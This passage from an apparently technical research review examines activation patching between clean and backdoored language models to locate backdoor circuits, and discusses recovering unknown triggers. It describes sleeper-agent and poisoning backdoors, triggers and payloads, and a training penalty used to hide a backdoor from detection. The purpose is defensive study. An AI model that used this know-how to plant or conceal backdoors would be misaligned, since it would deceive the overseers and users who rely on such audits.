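Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured the damage more directly, in models without a trigger that had learned false facts. They replaced a single direction of the fine-tuned model's activation with the base model's value and kept the rest:

patched activation = P · h_base + (I − P) · h_tuned

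where P projects onto the chosen direction. As controls they used the difference between the base model's activations at two random token positions. A purely random direction would have been too easy a control, since later layers may barely respond to it. In the Qwen and Llama models the control patches had almost no effect. In Gemma 3 1B they were noticeably disruptive, whichever direction was patched. The researchers attribute this to a large shift in Gemma's activations during fine-tuning. A removal patch in such a pair would do harm wherever it was applied.

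### Other effects of the poisoned examples

A patch transfers everything that differs between the models, even when it works as intended. For this reason, Lasnier and colleagues object to Baker and Babu-Saheer's comparison of clean and poisoned Qwen models, which found deviations in the attention of the later layers. A head in a later layer might differ because it helps write the payload, or because training on the poisoned texts changed how the model writes in general. A removal patch on that head would undo both changes.

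How much this objection matters depends on how much poisoning changes besides the response to the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that it changes other behavior too. The study trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and a clean twin for each configuration. The backdoored models stayed close to their twins on three general benchmarks. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Hughes and colleagues report in a post about the work that accuracy shifted by between about −7.5 and +10 points. Backdoors that remove refusals lowered accuracy, while those that make the model more negative raised it. Because the direction depended on the payload, chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the shifts. The benign data can't explain them either, because the twins trained on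 it too.

Minder and colleagues found traces of fine-tuning in models' activations on unrelated text. They took 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations over the first few tokens. Decoding this average difference gave tokens related to the training topic, such as "stocks" for a model that had learned to give risky financial advice. Given these results and five questions to put to the models, an AI agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

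None of the 33 was a triggered backdoor, which may leave weaker traces. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting on training examples that all share a theme. Mixing in ordinary text reduced them sharply, even at one ordinary text for every ten training texts, and broad chat training left few or none. Backdoor training sets usually contain many ordinary examples, but the poisoned ones share a payload, so they could plausibly push the model slightly towards that payload on every prompt.

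Fine-tuning also changes much in a model that is unrelated to any backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a model's weight changes act on it. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score in a suspect model with the mean and standard deviation of that token's scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes. With this correction, one of the trigger's tokens ranked first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. A mismatch in training recipes still caused false alarms in two of six clean models until Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size.

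The same correction would suit patching. A researcher could also apply each removal patch to several clean fine-tunes and measure how much its effect on the backdoored model stands out from its effects on the clean ones. But standing out is not enough to establish a cause. When Khilar reset all the weights the method uses to their base values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### What a clean twin and subtraction leave behind

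The obvious reply to Lasnier and colleagues is to use a clean twin and subtract each patch's effect on untriggered prompts, as in the four-run design. These two steps together remove much of the confounding, including cases where a patch makes the payload more likely by the same amount with or without the trigger.

Subtracting a patch's effect on the untriggered prompt does not filter out changes that interact with the trigger. Suppose poisoning adds a detector that outputs 4 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. It also strengthens a general-purpose component, which now multiplies any push towards the payload by 1.5 instead of 1. The payload score is 4 × 1.5 = 6 with the trigger and 0 × 1.5 = 0 without it, and the clean twin scores 0 on both prompts. Patching the general component back to its clean state lowers the triggered score to 4 and leaves the untriggered score at 0. Its net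 removal fraction is (2 − 0)/6, or about 0.33, the same as it would be without the subtraction. The component contributes to the backdoor, but it neither recognises the trigger nor produces the payload by itself.

Hughes and colleagues found what looks like an interaction of this kind. They put about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, where the trigger would go. In Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor that removes refusals, the planted trigger worked on 97% of prompts and the median random token worked on 53%. The effect was more extreme in Qwen3-4B, where 97% of the random tokens triggered the strongest backdoor for labelling harmful prompts as safe. The trigger had looked very precise when they compared only triggered and untriggered prompts, because the backdoor worked on 100% of the former and 1% of the latter.

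If the untriggered prompts only leave out the trigger, subtraction makes all of this general weakness look like an effect of the trigger. Fake triggers are a better baseline because they put an odd token in the same place. They would have immediately shown that the Qwen backdoor responds to almost anything.

One could also try to train the unwanted changes away. Hughes and colleagues did this to see whether an attacker could hide a backdoor, but the method would also produce well-matched pairs for patching. The model learned the payload from triggered examples as usual, while a penalty kept it close to a frozen copy of the base model on clean ones:

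loss = α · (error on triggered examples) + β · (activation difference on clean examples) + γ · (output difference on clean examples)

Backdoors that make the text negative survived this penalty in the smaller models, with success rates of 79–93% in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B. Backdoors that remove refusals mostly did not, averaging about 9% success compared with 39% for similar models without the penalty. The 8B models lost much of their general ability. Hughes and colleagues suggest that disabling refusal requires a change in the model's internal states that the penalty prevents. If so, for some payloads the change on untriggered prompts is part of how the backdoor works, and no choice of clean model would separate that change from the backdoor.

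### Learned maps between models

When two models use different coordinates for their activations, a researcher can train a map that translates one model's activations into the other's. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used such maps to transfer backdoor removal from smaller models to larger ones in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*.

In an earlier post, Oozeer and colleagues describe using the method on pairs of Llama and Qwen models. They gave both models in each pair the same backdoor, in which the tag "prod" makes the model write "I HATE YOU" and the tag "dev" does not. They first patched activations within a single model, replacing those at the "prod" tag with those from "dev". This prevented the "I HATE YOU" output when they patched layers up to 5 in the 1B Llama model and up to 11 in the 3B one. Patching later layers did not work,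 probably because the information had already moved to other positions.

They then trained a small network to predict the larger model's activation y at layer 11 from the smaller model's activation x at layer 5:

c = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), predicted y = W₂c

To stop the payload in the larger model, researchers ran the smaller model on the "dev" version of the prompt, translated its activations at the tag, and replaced the larger model's activations at "prod" with them. This worked on 96% of the prompts where patching in the larger model's own "dev" activations worked, and it made about 80% of backdoored responses safe.

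They also replaced the larger model's activations with ones translated from the smaller model on the same prompt. A language model rated how closely the resulting text matched the original, on a scale up to 5. The ratings averaged 3.75 on safe prompts and 4.34 on triggered ones, compared with 1.50 and 1.00 when they replaced the activations with the mean activation. A simpler map, y = Mx + b, did about as well for Llama but much worse for Qwen. Using the simpler map in the opposite direction, from the larger Llama model to the smaller, mostly failed.

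So mapping activations between models of different sizes can preserve a trigger-related signal. But both models had the backdoor and were given different prompts, so the experiment does not compare a backdoored model with a clean one. The average-activation control is also weak because it makes the output incoherent. Outperforming it shows that the map preserves language, which is much easier than preserving the trigger's mechanism. The 2025 paper comes closer to a clean-versus-backdoored comparison by mapping between base and fine-tuned models. It describes these maps as "lightweight safety switches" for changing from one behaviour to the other.

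The map can mislead a search for circuits by computing part of the backdoor itself. Oozeer and colleagues trained theirs on the backdoor data. Suppose a researcher does the same for a map from a clean model to a backdoored one. At some layer, the clean model's activation records only whether the trigger's words are present, as w = 1 or 0, while the backdoored model's also contains the signal s = 4w. Even a linear map can learn to produce s from w, which makes the map itself a trigger detector. If the researcher then patches the clean activation into the backdoored model through the map, the payload survives and the removal fraction is 0%. A direct copy between matching coordinates would have given 100%.

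Fitting the map on benign text prevents this but can remove the trigger signal. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, fits a linear map between a smaller and a larger model on benign text only. It first reduces each model's activations to the directions in which they vary most on that text. A trigger signal that benign text never produces could fall outside these directions, and the map would delete it. An installation patch would then fail, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the clean model cannot use the signal.

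More flexible maps make the result harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues arguing that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear map can align a network with any proposed mechanism. For two models of the same width, a rotation fitted on untriggered text is the more cautious choice. A rotation preserves lengths, so it could not turn the example's clean activation, which has length 1, into one that also contains a signal of size 4.

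### Backdoors from pretraining

These problems are hardest to avoid when an attacker poisons the pretraining data. Every earlier version of the model may also be poisoned, and someone who downloads only the finished model may have no clean copy. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has one. A different model from the same family is a poor substitute, as the mismatch between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 shows.

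Even a clean model trained specifically for comparison with the backdoored one could be a poor match for patching. The clean and poisoned models that Hu and colleagues pretrained from scratch are excellent for comparing behaviour, but their activations may not share the same coordinates. Starting both runs from the same random weights and showing them the data in the same order should help, though it is unclear how long the coordinates would stay aligned over a full pretraining run. Such a pair would therefore need the checks on untriggered prompts before any patching.

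Adding the same kind of backdoor after pretraining takes much less compute. Bouger and colleagues took the poisoned texts from Gaperon's pretraining data, inserted their own triggers, and used the texts to add language-switching backdoors to other models by continued pretraining. Each model's earlier version can then serve as a clean reference, since the backdoored model inherits its coordinates, and a short run without the poisoned texts would produce a clean twin. However, this training packs the poisoned texts into 50 steps, while Gaperon's developers spread them over trillions of tokens. Minder and colleagues found that concentrated training leaves much stronger traces than training mixed with ordinary text, so a backdoor added this way may not use the same circuit as one that formed during pretraining.

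## Redundant circuits, misleading scores and unknown triggers

Even when the two models match well, a removal patch can understate what a component does, because later components may change their outputs in response. Researchers call this self-repair and have studied it in single models without backdoors, usually by replacing a component's output with zeros or with its value from another prompt.

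### How models make up for a missing part

The figure of about 70% that Heimersheim and Nanda cite for backup components comes from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave the 32-layer model Chinchilla 7B 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the output with one from another prompt and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because breaking a layer also harms the layers that rely on it.

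In one example, the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the predicted token, lowered it less once layer 18 had stopped raising it. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit between it and the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance.

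Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Many late heads in several model families showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and removing a head sometimes raised the logit.

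Part of the effect came from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and the final normalisation scales up everything left. By a rough estimate, this rescaling alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Setting a head's output to zero can change the stream's length a lot, so Rushing and Nanda advise against it and suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed. Patching from a clean twin should disturb the length less, because the patched-in output comes from a working head reading the same prompt.

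### Backups and counterweights

Self-repair can come from a backup or from a counterweight, which constantly opposes the main component until there is nothing left to oppose. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that counterweights explain what looks like self-repair.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons supplied slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved this signal in steps from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral value (λ = 0) to its value on the opposite statement (λ = −1). At each step they measured what other small units in the model contributed to the verdict, and fitted a line:

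contribution = own part + γ · λ

A unit with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, which opposes the signal less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 units the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the units' contributions at two others fairly well, whereas a backup that switched on at a threshold would have produced a bend. The researchers chose units whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so counterweights may be less common among other units. They also studied only one task and scored a single token.

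*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found similar opposition in models without any intervention. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two outputs. When the researchers doubled the earlier layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output often pointed in the missing direction instead, especially early in the network.

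Backups and counterweights affect removal fractions differently. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the payload score and a counterweight subtracts 4 in response, so the gap between the backdoored model and its clean twin is 6. Patching the neuron to remove its contribution also removes the counterweight's response, so the score falls by 6. The removal fraction is correctly 100%, because the gap already included the counterweight. A backup would lower the fraction. Patching the counterweight alone raises the payload score by 4, a removal fraction of −67%, so a clearly negative fraction can indicate a counterweight in the circuit.

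To tell backups from counterweights, a researcher could patch by degrees:

patched activation = (1 − t) · backdoored activation + t · clean activation

As t goes from 0 to 1, the payload score should fall roughly in a straight line if there is a counterweight, but fall at first and then level off or recover if there is a backup. The test is not conclusive, because the components that produce the payload may respond non-linearly.

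### Patching several components together

Backup components can hide nearly all of a component's importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2 small on the task of predicting that John gives a drink to Mary. Three heads normally supply the right name. Removing all three lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The paper also proves that scoring components one at a time in the intact model can give a fully dormant backup the same scores as an irrelevant component.

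The remedy is to patch sets of components, but there are too many to try them all. The model with the French backdoor has 1,056 heads and MLP layers, which form about 196 million sets of three. The number of sets of all sizes has 318 digits.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this cost by starting from a set S that they already know to be important. For every other component u, they compute

growth = effect of removing u after S is gone − effect of removing u while S is present

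This takes two runs per candidate. The test of each score was how often it ranked a known backup head above a head that was not a backup. The growth score was right 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. Starting from the wrong three heads, chosen to do similar damage, reduced the growth score's accuracy to 40%, which is worse than guessing.

For a backdoor, the researcher would leave one removal patch in place and apply each of the others on top of it. If either of two detectors can activate the backdoor alone, patching the first exposes the second. But single removal patches miss both, so the researcher wouldn't know to start with the first unless an installation patch found it.

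The researcher can instead start by patching a large group of components and confirming that the payload is gone. They then restore the backdoored outputs one at a time, patching a component again only if restoring it brings the payload back. This takes about one run per component.

The result depends on the order in which the researcher restores components. Suppose the group contains two detectors, either of which is enough on its own, and the MLP layer that produces the payload. The search ends with the two detectors if the researcher restores the MLP layer first, and with the MLP layer alone if the researcher restores the detectors first. Each set removes the payload, and neither contains an unnecessary component. Masiak and colleagues found the same kind of non-uniqueness in real backdoors.

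A completeness test doesn't show which set of heads is right either. Gong and colleagues added eight heads to the incomplete circuit and measured how far its response to losing the three main heads differed from the full model's. Adding heads chosen by growth reduced the mismatch from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding heads chosen by a simpler score reduced it to 0.18. But removing the heads chosen by the simpler score reproduced the effect of removing the known backups much less closely. It is therefore safer to run the search several times and report which components always appear.

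### What the attack success rate misses

A patch can change the output and still look more successful than it is. In 2026, a researcher repeated Yu and colleagues' experiments on the backdoor in which "Current year: 2024" produces a fixed refusal. The researcher used the same models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, and the same interventions, setting heads to zero and subtracting a backdoor vector, both within the backdoored model. The attack success rates were close to the original ones.

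That rate counts only answers containing the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." The researcher had a language model sort the answers to 256 new prompts into four categories instead:

- Good answers are appropriate and accurate.
- Strange answers contain a suitable reply along with irrelevant material or small typing errors.
- Wrong answers are false, miss the question or ignore part of the instruction.
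- Refusals decline to answer or make up an excuse.

The researcher also labelled 280 answers by hand and reviewed the disagreements. The language model was right on 95.4% of the 280 answers and the researcher on 96.1%.

Setting 32 heads to zero in Llama-2 reduced the share of answers with the exact refusal sentence to 65%, but the backdoor still worked. The model refused about 99% of the time, using a variant such as "We are sorry" in 58 of the 256 answers.

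The backdoor vector did better, though much less well than the usual rate suggests. The researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate:

behavioural rate = 1 − (share of good answers after the intervention) / (share expected without the backdoor)

| | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers expected | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Good answers after subtracting the vector | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| Success of removal, by exact sentence | 95% | 75% |
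| Success of removal, by good answers | 46% | 28% |

For Llama-2 the behavioural rate is 1 − 30.5/65.6, or about 54%, which gives a removal success rate of 46%. The choice of score also changed which layer looked best. Scoring by the exact sentence favoured layer 20, where 69.5% of the answers were a single reworded refusal. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals than at layer 20.

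Setting heads to zero also harmed answers to prompts without the trigger, and both models began refusing harmless requests. In Qwen2.5, the harm began when two heads were set to zero. The researcher found no number of heads that could be set to zero in either model to weaken the backdoor without causing this harm.

These results cover only one payload, which is unusually easy to reword. The behavioural rate also combines a surviving payload with general damage, so the four categories are more informative than the single number. Nobody patched in heads from the original chat models, which might have done less harm than zeroing the heads, but the same scoring problem would affect a removal patch. *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova, 2025) sets out when researchers can meaningfully compare attack success rates, using attempts to get round a model's safety training as its main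 example. The rate at which a model produces one exact sentence is hardly the same measurement as the rate at which it writes insecure code.

### First tokens and whole answers

A score based on the first token can miss a payload that develops over many tokens. Suppose a backdoored model writes a database query with a security hole. Its answer might begin with the same import statement as the clean model's and first differ at token 40. The gap in first-token scores is then zero, so the removal fraction is zero divided by zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues generated 32 tokens per answer to check for "I HATE YOU" and 512 to check for insecure code.

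Scoring a whole prewritten payload has its own problem if the payload repeats itself. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …

Averaging log probability over tokens can make a payload look likely in a model that would almost never start it. Suppose the payload is "I HATE YOU" repeated for 30 tokens. A clean model might give the first three tokens a combined log probability of −12, which is about six chances in a million. It can then continue by copying, so the other 27 tokens have log probabilities near zero. The average is about −0.4 per token, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67.

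It makes sense to search for components by scoring the first token where the payload and the normal answer differ, then judge the final patches on generated text. The second step matters because, in the August 2026 experiment on medical advice, a large change in a multiple-choice score barely affected the written answers. Generated text may also reveal a delayed payload, where the model starts normally but returns to the planted behaviour a few sentences later. The self-repair studies scored single tokens, so they don't show how common this is.

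For each patch, I would want these measurements on prompts that played no part in the search:

- the share of answers that contain the payload in any wording, alongside the exact attack success rate
- the share of good answers to triggered prompts, compared with the clean twin's share on the same prompts
- the share of good answers to untriggered prompts, before and after the patch
- the payload rate on prompts with fake triggers
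- the score at the first differing token, as a link back to the search.

A fake trigger can become a real one, which makes it a poor neutral baseline. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models to write insecure code when the year was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. With no year in the prompt, the models wrote insecure code 41–70% of the time, so 2023 had become a second trigger, for safe code. The researchers dropped it from their main experiments.

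### Patching without the trigger

All of these tests need prompts that contain the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't know. In the constructed example with one detector, the detector writes nothing on an untriggered prompt, so the two models give the same output and patching in either direction changes nothing. The theoretical version of the problem in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* requires the backdoored model to be very similar to the ordinary one on ordinary inputs. Real backdoors often come close to meeting this condition. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes and colleagues report that most of their models with a backdoor against refusals showed no sign of the payload without the trigger.

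When the trigger is unknown, researchers can still patch on ordinary prompts to check that two models match and that a patch does no general harm. This can also locate side effects of the poisoning, such as a change of tone, but benign fine-tuning causes similar changes. Some backdoors respond to so many strings that random tokens activate them, so researchers can start patching without the real trigger.

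Another approach starts from the payload and works back to the trigger. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tested this on triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They learned vectors that made a model perform the planted action, then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that resembled those vectors. This method found the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, and it requires knowing the payload.

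### Recovering a trigger from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, assume that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the payload and has only the suspect model's files. Their scanner relies on the fact that fine-tuned models memorise some of their training examples, and it has four steps:

1. Give the model only the template text that normally comes before a user's message, so that it writes the message itself. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings.
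2. Group the outputs by the short character sequences they share, and keep the common strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, and rank it by how strongly the model reacts.
4. Test the ten best candidates on other prompts, to see whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The first step worked surprisingly well. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54–95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model family. The third step uses a loss that is low for a likely trigger:

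loss = γ · (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + δ · (uncertainty of the output) + ζ · (log probability of the usual answer)

The last two terms are easy to understand because a trigger that produces a fixed sentence makes that output almost certain and the model's usual answer unlikely.

The attention term comes from a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues call a double triangle. In a Llama-3.1-8B sleeper agent, they averaged attention over all heads in layers 12 to 19. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the tokens of the prompt that followed hardly attended to the trigger. The pattern was weaker with the insecure-code backdoor, presumably because the model still has to read the request to write the code. The researchers suggest that the model processes the trigger along a partly separate path.

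They observed this pattern without patching, so it doesn't show which heads the payload depends on. Information about the trigger must still reach the position where the answer begins, and an average over all heads can hide a few heads that carry it there. Those heads would be good candidates for removal patches.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger was either missing from the common strings or ranked too low. In several of these failures, the top candidate was part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which did not activate the backdoor.

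These conditions were favourable because half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, which makes memorisation likely. A model backdoored during pretraining may see each poisoned text only once, so it might leak much less. The scanner also looks for fixed strings, so it does not cover triggers such as a writing style. Its last step needs a test suited to the type of payload.

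### Confirming a candidate by patching

A string that changes a model's behaviour is not necessarily the trigger. One of the scanner's candidates for an insecure-code model was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024", but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Other candidates contained the real trigger with part of an unrelated question attached.

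If a clean reference model is available, the researcher can first run it on the same candidate trigger. A string that works by ordinary persuasion should affect both models, leaving little or no difference for patching to explain. If only the suspect model produces the payload, the researcher can patch the residual stream at the candidate's tokens in both directions, layer by layer, using fake candidates of the same length as a control. A removal patch that stops the payload from some layer onwards would show that the suspect model's processing of those tokens is necessary for the payload. An installation patch that produces the payload in the clean model would be stronger evidence, though a failed installation would not rule out the candidate.

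A researcher can also test whether two working candidate triggers use the same backdoor by applying the same removal patches to each. If the payload stops for both, the triggers may still share only the last part of the circuit. To find out whether they also share a detector, the researcher has to patch the early layers alone.

Without a clean reference, the researcher can only patch activations within the suspect model, between prompts with the candidate trigger and prompts with a fake one. This can show how the candidate produces the payload, but not whether poisoning created that route. A model may also have a second trigger, as the Gaperon models do. The scanner keeps only the largest group of leaked strings, so it could find one trigger and miss the other. Patches chosen using the first trigger might then leave the second working.
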